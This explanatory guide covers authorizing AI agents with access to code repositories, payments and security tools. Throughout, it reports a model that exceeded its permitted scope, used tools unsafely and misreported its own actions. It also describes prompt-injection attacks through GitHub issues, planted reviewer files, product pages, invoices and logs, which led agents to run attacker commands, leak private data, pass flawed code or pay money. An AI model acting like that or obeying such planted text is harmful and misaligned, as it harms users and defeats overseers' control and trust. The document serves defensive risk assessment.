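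The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, found that agencies and vendors can struggle to decide when in a purchase to assess risk. Assessing an AI agent only before the contract is signed is not enough, because the buyer may give it the most dangerous credentials afterwards.

AIUC-1 is a private certification standard for AI agents. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, it requires safeguards to prevent tool calls from executing unauthorized actions, and it requires expert third parties to evaluate tool calls at least every three months. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* lists the third-party evaluation as mandatory.

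Regular outside testing is a strength, but a certificate for a vendor's product can't show what the agent would do with the shop's own payment key. If the shop adds a tool the day after a test, that tool may go untested for three months. The Cloud Security Alliance places tests for unauthorized tool calls under reliability, alongside false outputs, and adversarial testing under security, so a buyer should ask whether testers tried to cause unauthorized calls or only watched for them in ordinary work.

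### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also decide not to release a model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

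The model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate what made the model worse at staying in scope and has given no new release date. These reports give no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how far the model fell short.

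OpenAI can change the model, add safeguards to its own products or withhold the release, but it can't narrow the payment keys or remove the tools that thousands of customers might connect to the model. The decision is therefore consistent with the claim that permissions come first, even though OpenAI is now working on the model. The shop controls its own permissions and has to check them even when the developer has approved the model.

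In OpenAI's tests, the model sometimes misreported its actions, so the employee who checks the shop's agent should read the payment service's records instead of the agent's final messages.

### What should reopen an authorization

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at staying within scope, so an official can't assume that a newer model is safer. OMB's definition of a "significant modification" provides a good general test. It covers a change to an AI system, or to how people use it, that alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. The shop's official can ask whether a change would make the red-team findings misleading, and respond as follows:

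| Change | Example at the shop | What the official should do |
|---|---|---|
| More authority | A $200 limit, a new tool or a broader key | Keep the change switched off until testers have tried it and the official has signed |
| A new source of text | The agent starts reading messages from a delivery company | Have testers attack through that source before the agent reads it in live work |
| A new model or new instructions | The vendor replaces the model | Repeat the recorded attacks and ordinary tasks, and try new attacks |
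| A change at an outside service | The hosting company shortens its 48-hour delay | Rate the affected calls again |
| New information about attacks | Researchers publish an attack on the same model | Find out whether it works on the shop's agent and what it could reach |
| An incident or a crossed threshold | The agent reaches the daily ceiling twice in a week | Suspend refunds until someone explains why |
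| A lapse in monitoring | Nobody checks the ledger for a week | Suspend refunds until the checks resume, or rescind the authorization |

Many of these reviews can be short. NIST advises organizations to reassess only the controls a change affects and to reuse earlier results where they can. If the shop lowers the refund limit to $40, a tester only needs to confirm that the new limit works.

The shop also has to learn about changes that other companies make. If a vendor replaces the model without notice, the test results can become misleading, so the contract should guarantee either a fixed version or advance warning.

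A change of official also prompts a review, even if the agent stays the same. Under NIST's procedure, the new official reads the existing decision and the package, then signs to accept the risk personally. If the risk seems too high, the new official can order a fresh review or let the agent continue on new terms, which do not by themselves extend the original end date.

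## Agents with access to code repositories

Suppose the shop revokes the hosting token that led its official to refuse the maintenance agent, then asks her to reconsider. The agent can only propose code changes, and an engineer approves each one. Whether the agent's code can run without a person's consent still depends on what happens when the agent saves a change.

A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them, recorded as commits. Developers usually collect commits on a separate branch and then open a pull request to ask the maintainers to merge that branch into the main one.

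### Why write access can be permission to run code

Code hosts can run programs automatically when something happens in a repository. GitHub's service for this, GitHub Actions, runs workflows defined in files stored in the repository. A push, a pull request or even a stranger's comment can start a workflow. GitHub runs it on a temporary machine, called a runner, which may hold secrets such as cloud credentials and publishing tokens. Many teams test, build and deploy their software this way.

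If the maintenance agent adds a test to its branch, the shop's workflow runs the test. A test is a program, so if the runner holds the token for deploying the website, the test can use that token before the engineer reviews the pull request. The engineer's approval protects the main branch but not the build. GitHub similarly warns that if workflows run without approval for its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

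The official therefore has to read the workflow files to find out what write access allows. If a push starts a run that has access to a deployment token, an agent that can push can probably deploy. Write access to a branch is much less dangerous if builds of unreviewed branches have no access to secrets or the live systems.

### Is everything in version control reversible?

Version control makes a coding agent's mistakes in files mostly reversible, and developers sometimes defend using an agent on these grounds. But many of the agent's actions also have effects outside the files.

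| Action | What it can cause | What version control can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on an issue | Discloses whatever the comment contains; may start a workflow | Nothing, because comments are not part of the version history |
| Push to a new branch | May start a build that runs the new code | The change to the files, but not what the build did |
| Open a pull request | Shows the change to everyone who can read the repository; may start tests | Nothing that people have already read |
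| Merge into the main branch | May deploy the change to customers | The change to the files, but not damage to customers' data |
| Force push to a shared branch | Removes colleagues' commits from the branch | The loss, but only if the server or a colleague still has the old history |
| Change a workflow file | Alters which programs run and which secrets they hold | The change to the file, but not the effects of runs that used it |
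| Read a secret | Lets anyone who obtains the secret act in other systems | Nothing; staff have to revoke the secret |
| Publish a release | Puts the code on other people's machines | The change to the source, but not the installed copies |

Version control can make leaked secrets a worse problem, because if an agent commits a password and deletes it in the next commit, the password is still in the history.

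*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a case at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. In December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude sorted issues, the bug reports and requests that users post. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow could not change the code, but it shared a cache (files saved to speed up later runs) with the nightly release workflow, which held Cline's publishing tokens. An instruction planted in an issue could lead Claude to run commands that tampered with the cache, and the release workflow would then run the attacker's code.

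Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, but Cline did not act until he published it on February 9. Cline then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. Staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a public software registry, and left the exposed one active. On February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. That version installed OpenClaw, the software behind the gym-booking agent, on users' machines. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

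Cline's audit found no unauthorized commits, so there was nothing in the repository to revert. Version control helped Cline investigate by letting it compare its published packages with the source code they were supposed to contain. But it could not uninstall OpenClaw from anyone's computer or make the exposed token secret again. The claim about reversibility is reasonable for an agent that tidies documentation in a repository whose workflows hold no secrets and deploy nothing. It fails once a change or a comment can trigger actions outside the repository.

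The case supports two changes to an authorization. Workflow runs that strangers can start should not share writable storage with runs that hold secrets. A person should also review every new or changed workflow file, since a single workflow gave every GitHub user a route to Cline's publishing tokens. Cline removed the issue-sorting workflows, stopped using caches where it handles publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens. It also now tests that revoked credentials no longer work.

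### One credential for public and private code

An agent can also do harm in a repository using only the permissions its user meant to give it. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated this with GitHub's Model Context Protocol server, which lets an agent work in a user's repositories. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, and planted an instruction in an issue in the public repository. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

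Claude read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one, naming private projects and revealing the user's salary and plans to move abroad. The desktop application asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow," a common result of approval fatigue.

The server had no bug to fix, because the user's credential permitted every call. The agent was a confused deputy. Invariant Labs recommends letting an agent work in only one repository per session, with software outside the model enforcing the rule. The company sells such software, but an organization can get much of the same protection by issuing a separate token for each repository. Some jobs need two repositories, such as updating an app and the library it uses. For those, a looser rule could block the agent from writing anything public after it has read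 something private.

### The assistant that treated a tag as consent

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues report two tests that their team at IBM Research ran on proprietary agents in 2025. The first agent was an assistant for resolving GitHub issues. When a developer tagged an issue, the assistant sent the issue's text and comments, with a copy of the repository, to one or more models that looked for the cause. If the developer used an editing tag, further models wrote a patch and returned it as a comment or a pull request.

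The testers had the source code and a separate copy of the system. They considered two attackers, an owner who could change the repository and a contributor who could only read the code and open issues. The contributor's access was enough to make the assistant run malicious commands. Once a developer tagged a malicious issue, the assistant used its terminal tool to run the attacker's commands. The testers used these commands to take control of the container, the partly isolated environment in which the assistant ran. From there they could reach storage that held copies of other repositories.

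The contributor could also corrupt the assistant's patches without taking over anything. When an issue described an error that did not match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. The shop's maintenance agent made the same mistake when it accepted a false report of double charges.

The assistant's developers had relied on three protections:

- **User review.** The developers told the testers that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." But GitHub can hide part of an issue's text when it displays the page, while the model receives all of it, so a careful user could tag an issue without seeing the planted instruction. The tag also came before the model had requested any command, so the user had no particular call to judge.
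- **Pattern matching.** The terminal tool compared each command with lists of permitted and banned patterns. Some permitted commands have lesser-known features that start other programs, and an attacker could attach a banned command to a permitted one. The lists described how commands were spelled, not what they did.
- **Existing monitoring.** The company's cloud monitoring looked for suspicious outside traffic. It did not flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

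The second test covered a platform where customers built their own chatbots with tools that could run Python code. When the testers asked for code that would give them control of the machine, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it. A debugging screen also let customers run their own tools without involving the model, so a refusal by the model would not have stopped them. The container had unrestricted outbound network access and kept data from earlier sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

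Eykholt and colleagues disclosed the findings and gave technical details to help with repairs, but they do not say what the developers fixed, so a buyer should ask for a retest. Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. The first assistant ran on open models from 2025. A newer model might perform better, but it would not fix the command filter or the container.

The first test gives an approving official reason to treat a tag as a request to start work and to check each call separately. The assistant should run with access to one repository, no unrelated credentials and only the outbound connections it needs. The second test supports the same isolation for any machine that runs model-written code, including a build runner.

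### Runs that strangers can start

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often public repositories have similar weaknesses. The researchers wrote software that traces text from strangers through a workflow to any step that could do harm, and ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI. It flagged 519, and after checking these by hand, the researchers judged 496 exploitable, about 4% of all the workflows, in 440 repositories. They based this count on analysis rather than attacks on the live projects, and the software missed some cases.

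In 84.5% of the exploitable workflows, an ordinary script acted on the model's answer. For example, a script might apply the label a model suggested for an issue. Removing the model's own tools does not help in these cases, because the script takes the action. The script should accept only answers from a fixed list.

Only 21 of 1,033 reusable components for adding AI to workflows had an explicit setting to restrict who could start the model. Among 881 workflows in which strangers' text could reach a sensitive step, 41% had an effective guard, and in most of those the guard came from the component rather than from the repository's maintainers. A maintainer who copies an example workflow will therefore often get only the protection that the example's author chose.

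A guard may also cover one tool but not another. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's component for running Claude in GitHub workflows could remove secrets from the environment where shell commands ran, but did not apply similar protection to its file-reading tool. In a laboratory test, planted text led Claude to read the workflow's Anthropic key. Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5.

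Microsoft advises that a workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The shop's maintenance agent has all three. A run that uses a commercial model can rarely avoid secrets entirely, because it needs a key to pay for the model. The shop can give that workflow its own key with a spending limit and keep every other secret out of the run.

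Microsoft also observed an attacker using an issue to make a documentation project's bot open a pull request containing malicious code. The code would have stolen visitors' login sessions if anyone had merged it and published the page. This supports using protected branches, which the repository host won't change unless set conditions are met, such as a person's approval.

Red teams need a real pipeline to find many of these failures. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) ran attacks in live GitHub workflows on temporary repositories and compared the results with three simulated benchmarks. Of the 14 attacks that worked in the live workflows, AgentDojo missed 10 and the other two benchmarks missed all 14. The simulations had no real runner, so they lacked the credentials that GitHub's software leaves on one.

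### What GitHub now enforces by default

Outside contributors usually propose changes from a fork, which is their own copy of the repository. In public repositories, GitHub runs ordinary pull-request workflows from forks with a read-only token and no secrets (GitHub, 2021). Maintainers can get around these limits with the `pull_request_target` trigger, which gives the workflow more access. Many have then let that workflow fetch and execute the contributor's code.

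GitHub has since restricted the trigger. The runs it starts now always take their workflow file from the main branch (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). In June 2026, GitHub released a version of its standard code-fetching step that refuses to fetch a fork's pull-request code in these runs, and it scheduled the same change to older supported versions for July (GitHub, 2026). Maintainers can opt out of this restriction, and it doesn't cover runs started by a comment or code that a workflow fetches in another way.

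GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a new restriction: runs that outsiders can start may read the main branch's cache but not write to it. This restriction would probably have blocked the route at Cline. GitHub (2026) has also announced plans to let organizations set rules for who may start workflows and which events may trigger them.

Most of these defaults restrict code, and an agent can be dangerous without running any of the stranger's code. If a workflow gives an agent a secret and a stranger's issue to read, the text of the issue may be enough. For its own agent, GitHub therefore adds further limits:

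| Default for Copilot cloud agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Only people with write access can start it, and it never receives comments from anyone else | A developer may assign it an issue that a stranger wrote |
| GitHub removes hidden text before the agent receives an issue or comment | A visible lie still gets through |
| It can push to only one branch, and cannot approve or merge a pull request | The person who reviews the change may miss a flaw |
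| Workflows do not run on its code until a person with write access approves them | An administrator can switch this off |
| The person who requested the change cannot approve it | A repository that requires no approvals gains nothing from this |

GitHub added the option to switch off workflow approval in March 2026. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for a person slows down testing. That is a fair reason to skip approval in a repository whose builds hold no secrets. In other repositories, the approving official should have to agree to switching it off, because the agent's code can then run before anyone has read it. An agent from another company may have none of these limits, and can do whatever its token and the repository's rules allow.

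### Does a second agent count as a second approval?

A team that wants faster merges could have one agent write the code and another approve it. The second agent would catch some mistakes, but an attacker only needs it to miss one particular flaw.

Isbarov and colleagues tested Claude's code review with a pull request that added a security module containing a subtle weakness. The pull request also added a project file with instructions for reviewers to leave that kind of code alone. The workflow loaded the file as if the repository's owners had written it, and Claude did not mention the weakness. In a run without the file, Claude found it.

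Attacks through such files, one to mislead the reviewer and one to steal a credential, both succeeded against seven of the nine models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both, so using a newer model helps. But the researchers ran each attack only five times, so the true success rate against these two models could still be as high as 43%. The two attacks written for Claude also worked in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face, so the problem isn't confined to GitHub.

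The same study compared defenses using nine attacks and five harmless reviews:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless reviews completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the repository token on the runner | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Remove instruction files and other files of the same type | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
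| Let the reviewer advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Every repository should use the first defense because it has no downside. Reviewing only trusted authors' code stopped every attack because all nine came from outsiders, but a public project probably wants the most help with outsiders' code. Taking away the agent's power to merge works better than the last row suggests, because the agent can no longer merge bad code by itself. But its review is still wrong, and a person who trusts the review may merge the code anyway.

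Adding more agents would not necessarily solve this. IBM's testers found that the GitHub assistant could already run several models and have a judge choose between their answers, but all the models worked from the same issue. The judge also compared answers only after the models had finished, too late to stop a command that one of them had run.

A second agent's review is therefore useful evidence for the person who approves the change, but it should not count as an approval. Engineers miss flaws too, and a tired one may do worse than a model on a long change. But an engineer has no reason to obey a planted file, and may wonder why a bug fix includes new instructions for reviewers. The shop should require a person to approve any change to workflow files or agent instructions, since these changes are usually rare and short enough to read properly. The reviewing agent should take its instructions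 from the main branch.

The approver must also be someone other than the author, and an agent makes it less obvious who the author is. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, only one person was involved, although the repository shows two accounts. GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval of a Copilot pull request, so another reviewer has to approve it. A developer who works alone can't meet that requirement and may be tempted to remove the approval rule. For a project that publishes software to other people, it would be safer to keep the rule and find an outside reviewer for releases and workflow changes.

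## Agents that make payments

The loss from a bad payment is usually known to the cent, whereas engineers may need days to work out the damage when an agent merges bad code. An official can also state a payment limit as a number that ordinary code can check. The law already has rules on whether a payer consented, but they are written for human payers.

### Which payments can be taken back

Suppose a shop uses an agent to order supplies and pay suppliers' invoices. If the agent orders boxes by card and they never arrive, the shop can dispute the charge through its bank, which may recover the money from the seller under the card network's rules (a chargeback). If the agent pays by instant bank transfer, the recipient can move the money on within seconds, and the shop's bank can usually only ask for it back. With most cryptocurrency transfers, no bank or network can cancel a confirmed payment,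 so the shop depends on the recipient to return it.

The same $480 payment can therefore be recoverable or destructive, depending on how the agent sends it. If the agent can choose the method, the official should rate the payment tool by the least reversible method it offers.

Chargebacks protect only the cardholder. If a shop's refund agent sends $48 to the wrong customer, the shop can't charge back the refund because it is the merchant.

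### Did the user consent to the agent, the purchase or the payment?

"The user authorized it" can mean three things. Suppose the shop's manager tells the purchasing agent to buy boxes:

- **The agent.** She gave this agent permission to spend the shop's money.
- **The purchase.** She asked for boxes, so a printer would be outside her consent even if the agent found a bargain.
- **The payee and amount.** She agreed to pay a particular company $180. If a fraudster's account receives the $180, she consented to the purchase but not to this payment.

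A stored card number is evidence for only the first question, and weak evidence, because anyone who has the number can use it. The bank sees the payee and the amount but not what the manager asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that banks discussed this gap at an industry conference in November, where panelists considered how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated to software.

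### How the Agent Payments Protocol records consent

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is designed to give all parties to a purchase a shared record of what the user approved. Google has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry standards body that is also drawing on a Mastercard proposal called Verifiable Intent.

The record consists of mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and a payment mandate, which covers the money. Either mandate can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, approving one particular purchase.

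If the manager is present, she sees the final cart and approves the closed mandates herself. If she wants the agent to buy boxes overnight, the purchase follows these steps:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One allows a pack of 400 boxes, of either of two listed types, from either of two merchants. The other allows a payment of up to $200 to those merchants.
2. A "trusted surface" shows her the terms. This is a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved. She confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. They name the agent's own cryptographic key, so nobody else can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
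3. That night the agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a statement of its contents and price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates. Both contain a hash of the merchant's statement, a short code that would change if anyone edited the statement.
5. The company that holds the shop's card details checks the payment mandates against the $200 limit and the list of payees. If they pass, it issues a payment token for this purchase.
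6. The merchant checks the cart against the checkout mandates and passes the token to its payment processor.
7. The processor confirms that the payment belongs to this cart and takes the money. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The signed limits and the agent's key show that the manager authorized the agent, and the list of goods shows that she authorized the purchase. She has approved only a range of payees and amounts, and the agent chooses within it. A merchant that is unsure whether an order fits the mandate can refuse it until she returns to approve the final cart.

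These checks are enforcement points because they must run in ordinary code, even when the company performing them also uses a language model. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key approved the mandate and that nobody has changed it since. The hash ties the payment to one cart, so a thief can't attach a stolen payment mandate to other goods.

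The signing key may belong to the company that provides the agent rather than to the manager, because the protocol also lets that company sign on the user's behalf if the other parties trust it. The same company may run the trusted surface and hold the card details. Its signature shows that the company vouches for the user's consent, which is weaker evidence than the user's own signature in a dispute between the user and the company.

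A signature also doesn't show that the agent chose well. The manager signed for either of two types of box, but the agent drafted that list after reading merchants' pages. If one merchant planted an instruction on its page, the list could include that merchant's overpriced boxes, and every later check would still pass. The protocol's designers accept this risk and rely on the mandate's limits to cap the loss. This is reasonable for a $200 order, but the protection depends on the limits someone has set.

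Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026) tested how easily an attacker could influence the choice of product. They built a shopping system on an earlier version of the protocol, with four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and always asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten runs without an attack, the system ranked sensible products first. The researchers then hid an instruction in one product's description, as a dishonest merchant could, and the system ranked that product first in all ten runs. In six of them, the choice clearly contradicted what the user wanted. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so it is less certain that the instruction caused the ranking.

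In a second attack, a malicious user tried to get other customers' data. The system disclosed it in two of ten runs and partly attempted to retrieve it in three more.

Ten runs of one task on one model give only a rough estimate of the success rates. At 95% confidence, the true rate for the first attack could be as low as 74%, and the rate for the second could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The researchers measured rankings and disclosures, not completed purchases. They used the version of the workflow in which the user approves the cart, so an attentive buyer could still have rejected the shoes, which would not be possible with an overnight purchase.

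The leak is a different kind of failure, because a payment signature is not designed to protect customer records. In one of the failed runs, the system accepted the user's claim to be someone else without verifying it. A developer should fix this with a login check outside the model, whatever payment protocol the system uses.

Two details of version 0.2 should be tested before anyone relies on it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* makes the shopping agent responsible for not using one open mandate for several purchases at once, but it also treats that agent as a potential attacker. The companies that handle the payment "MAY" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to, so a buyer should ask whether its own provider rejects them.

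The documentation is also unclear about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but one of its examples gives the limit as 100.50. Its definition of a total budget gives no unit. If one program writes a $200 budget as 20,000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the agent can spend $20,000. A tester can catch this by attempting a payment just above the intended limit.

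### Rules that exist only in the prompt

FinBot is a deliberately vulnerable practice target from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. It simulates an agent that approves invoices for a fictional film company. Players try to trick it into approving payments.

Praxen's *FinBot Analysis Report* (2026) describes an automated review, without attacks, that compared FinBot's code with 15 rules for the agent's behavior. The code fully enforced one rule, which required the agent to record each decision and its reasons. It partly enforced four and did not enforce the other ten.

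The rules required a person to approve any invoice above a threshold, but the function that marks an invoice as paid never checked the amount. The agent was supposed to pay only approved vendors, but the software approved every new vendor automatically. The model decided whether to run the fraud check. Anyone could change the agent's goals through an administration page that required no login. A backup routine, used when the model was unavailable, could approve a large invoice if the business context seemed urgent.

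These numbers show what a red team should look for in real products, but not how common such flaws are there, because FinBot is vulnerable by design. The team can send a large invoice directly to the payment function, bypassing the model, and check whether the code refuses it. It should repeat the test with the model switched off, since a backup routine may have its own rules.

Praxen warns that fixing any single flaw would not stop a planted instruction from leading to a payment. That is true of most of the flaws, but an amount check inside the payment function would block every oversized payment, whatever the model had read. Smaller fraudulent invoices would still get through.

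In *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* (2026), a post promoting its own testing product, the security vendor Palo Alto Networks describes an attack on a financial assistant. The company's automated attacker presented a real withdrawal as a harmless test, and the assistant reported that it had taken $900 from a customer's wallet. The assistant did not ask for confirmation or check whether the requester was entitled to the money.

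The company calls the withdrawal real and irreversible and cites the transaction number in the agent's reply as proof. But the post includes no ledger record to confirm that reply, and it omits the target's identity and the number of failed attempts. The account is good evidence that this kind of deception can work, but an official can't use it to estimate how often it does.

The agent was a confused deputy because it could withdraw money for anyone who asked. The payment service could have added a simple check by requiring the wallet's owner to log in and confirm the withdrawal on a screen the agent does not control.

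### From one finding to payment limits

Suppose a red team tests the shop's purchasing agent by emailing it 20 fake invoices for $4,800 each, all from a company the shop has never dealt with. In seven cases, the agent adds the company to the supplier records and pays the invoice with test funds. A single credential lets it create the payee, approve the invoice and send the payment.

The official could start with a limit of $500 per payment. By itself, this limit is easy to defeat. The fraudster sends ten invoices for $480, and the agent pays the same $4,800 in ten permitted payments. In general, a fraudster who wants a total of $T$ under a limit of $c$ per payment needs only

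$$\left\lceil \frac{T}{c} \right\rceil$$

payments, where the brackets mean rounding up. Halving the limit roughly doubles the number of invoices he has to send, which costs him almost nothing.

A daily limit of $1,500 would stop the fourth $480 payment each day, limiting the first day's loss to $1,440. But the fraudster could collect the rest by the fourth day if nobody noticed, so someone needs to check each day's payments before the next day's money goes out.

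A limit for each payee has a similar weakness. If the shop lets the agent pay each of its forty suppliers up to $500 a day, the agent can spend $20,000 a day without exceeding any limit. Dakota, which sells payment software, doesn't let customers add a payee to an agent's mandate unless there is also a ceiling on total spending, because each new payee would otherwise increase the amount the agent can spend.

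AP2's *Payment Mandate* distinguishes a range for each payment from a budget for all payments under one signed mandate, but that budget doesn't limit spending across mandates. If the manager signs five mandates with budgets of $1,500 each, the agent can spend $7,500 in total. The shop therefore needs to enforce its daily limit at the account that all the money leaves from.

Suppose the shop pays about 60 invoices a month, averaging $250, or roughly $750 per working day. The official could authorize the agent on these terms:

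| Term | Setting | What it does about the finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit per payment** | $500; the manager releases anything larger | Blocks the original $4,800 invoices |
| **Daily limit** | $1,500 in any 24 hours, across all payees and agents | Stops a split invoice after three payments |
| **Known payees** | The account must match a supplier record that the agent can read but not change | Blocks a company that exists only in an email |
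| **Holding period** | No payment for three working days after anyone adds a payee or changes an account number | Gives an employee time to phone the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice |
| **Separate identities** | The agent can only propose payments; a separate program with its own credential applies the limits and releases them | Prevents a hijacked agent from paying by itself |
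| **Daily check** | Payments go out only on working days, after an employee has checked the previous day's list | Keeps the possible loss between checks to $1,500 |

Measuring the daily limit over any 24 hours prevents the agent from spending $1,500 just before midnight and another $1,500 just after.

The separate identities matter most, because the other limits depend on them. If the agent's credential could release payments or edit the supplier records, a planted instruction could make the agent bypass all the other limits. The program that releases payments should also be ordinary code, because an invoice that misleads the agent could also mislead a second language model that reads it.

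The holding period is the most inconvenient term. A new supplier that wants payment in advance will have to wait, unless the manager makes the same phone call and then pays from her own account. If eight of the 60 invoices exceed $500, she will also have to release about two a week, which is few enough that she can read each one properly.

Some fraud remains possible. A genuine supplier could add $40 to every invoice, and every payment would still satisfy the terms. An employee could make the phone call and believe a fraudster who answers. The shop could then lose up to $1,500 before the next check, and the official has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

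The red team should retest by emailing the 20 invoices again. It should also use the agent's credential to request a release directly, split an invoice into small payments, and change an existing supplier's account number on the day a payment is due.

### Who bears the loss

Whether a payment counts as authorized often decides who loses the money. In the United States, the answer depends on the kind of payment, according to the legal summary in Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*:

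| Payment | When the payer is bound | Who tends to bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account (Regulation E) | The law presumes a transfer is authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions | The consumer |
| Consumer's credit card (Regulation Z) | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes cases where it exceeded its instructions | The consumer, unless the goods were not accepted or not delivered as agreed; then usually the merchant |
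| Business payment order or any wire transfer (Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A) | The bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The customer, even if nobody authorized the payment |

In the first two rows, legal liability depends mostly on whether the user authorized an agent, and much less on whether she wanted the particular purchase or payee. A consumer who gives an agent her banking password may therefore have to pay for whatever it buys, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's instructions or the bank broke its own security procedures.

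The shop's supplier payments fall under the last row, so its official should assume the shop will bear the loss if its agent pays a fraudster by bank transfer. The shop can also lose money as a seller. If a customer's agent orders the wrong kettle by credit card and the customer rejects it, the shop may have to refund the payment.

The law is least settled on disputes between a user and the company that provides the agent. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep records. Following these rules probably protects a company from Visa's penalties, but according to Mondaq's summary, customers could still sue the company for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority. The shop's contract with its agent vendor should therefore specify who pays when the agent exceeds its instructions.

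British rules tie authentication more closely to the payment itself. Strong customer authentication, the identity check required for many electronic payments, requires the payer to know the amount and the payee. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* raises the question of how an agent could meet that requirement when it chooses both the amount and the payee after the user has left. A user might authenticate once when setting up the agent, or add particular merchants to a list of trusted payees. According to the article, neither method is likely to be sufficient in every case.

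Regulators seem to have given little specific direction in 2026. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office observed that agents were already influencing how some people shop, but the Solicitors Journal article in February identified no specific guidance on who is liable for an agent's payments. In December, *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, still described regulation as lagging behind the risk that fraudsters will deceive agents instead of people. The card networks have acted faster, but their rules bind only companies that use them.

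Until the rules are clearer, many disputes will probably depend on records. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that the party that can prove what the agent was allowed to do will often have the stronger claim. A signed mandate could prove this. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests that a card network could compare the mandate with the disputed purchase, although the protocol leaves dispute rules to others.

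A signed mandate can also be used against the person who signed it. If a planted instruction led the agent to buy overpriced boxes within the manager's limits, the merchant could produce a valid mandate for those boxes. To contest the charge, the manager's shop would need the text the agent read before choosing them, which the mandate does not contain. The shop should keep the agent's full call log for at least as long as it or a customer can dispute a payment.

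## Agents that operate security tools

A call log can settle a disputed payment only if nobody has tampered with it. Agents that do security work often have some control over logs, alerts and firewalls, so an agent that makes a mistake or is hijacked could remove the evidence of its own failure.

Agents that operate security tools are of two main kinds, defensive and testing. A defensive agent reads logs and alerts, and may close an alert, isolate a machine (cut it off from the network) or change a firewall rule. A testing agent probes systems for weaknesses so that their owner can fix them. Its work would be an attack if aimed at the wrong system, so its main safeguard is its scope, meaning the systems it may attack and the methods it may use.

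### Defensive agents read what attackers write

The online shop might have an agent that reviews security alerts at night. An intruder trying to get into the shop's administration page can write a false explanation into the log the agent reads, because the log records some of what he types. For example, he could claim that the shop's contractor is running a planned test. If the agent accepts this explanation, it will close the alerts.

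The shop can't solve this by keeping strangers' text away from the model, because the agent's job is to read the traces that attackers leave. A wrongly closed alert is also harder to notice than a wrong refund, which appears in the ledger, because people seldom look at closed alerts again. If the agent can also switch off the detection rule, later alerts from that rule will never appear.

An analyst could recheck a random 5% of closed alerts. If the agent closes 2,000 alerts a month, 1% of them wrongly, the analyst would probably find at least one mistake among the 100 she checks. But an intruder may need the agent to close only one particular alert, and the sample would miss it 95% of the time. It is safer to send every alert about the agent's own accounts, the logs or the monitoring system to a person.

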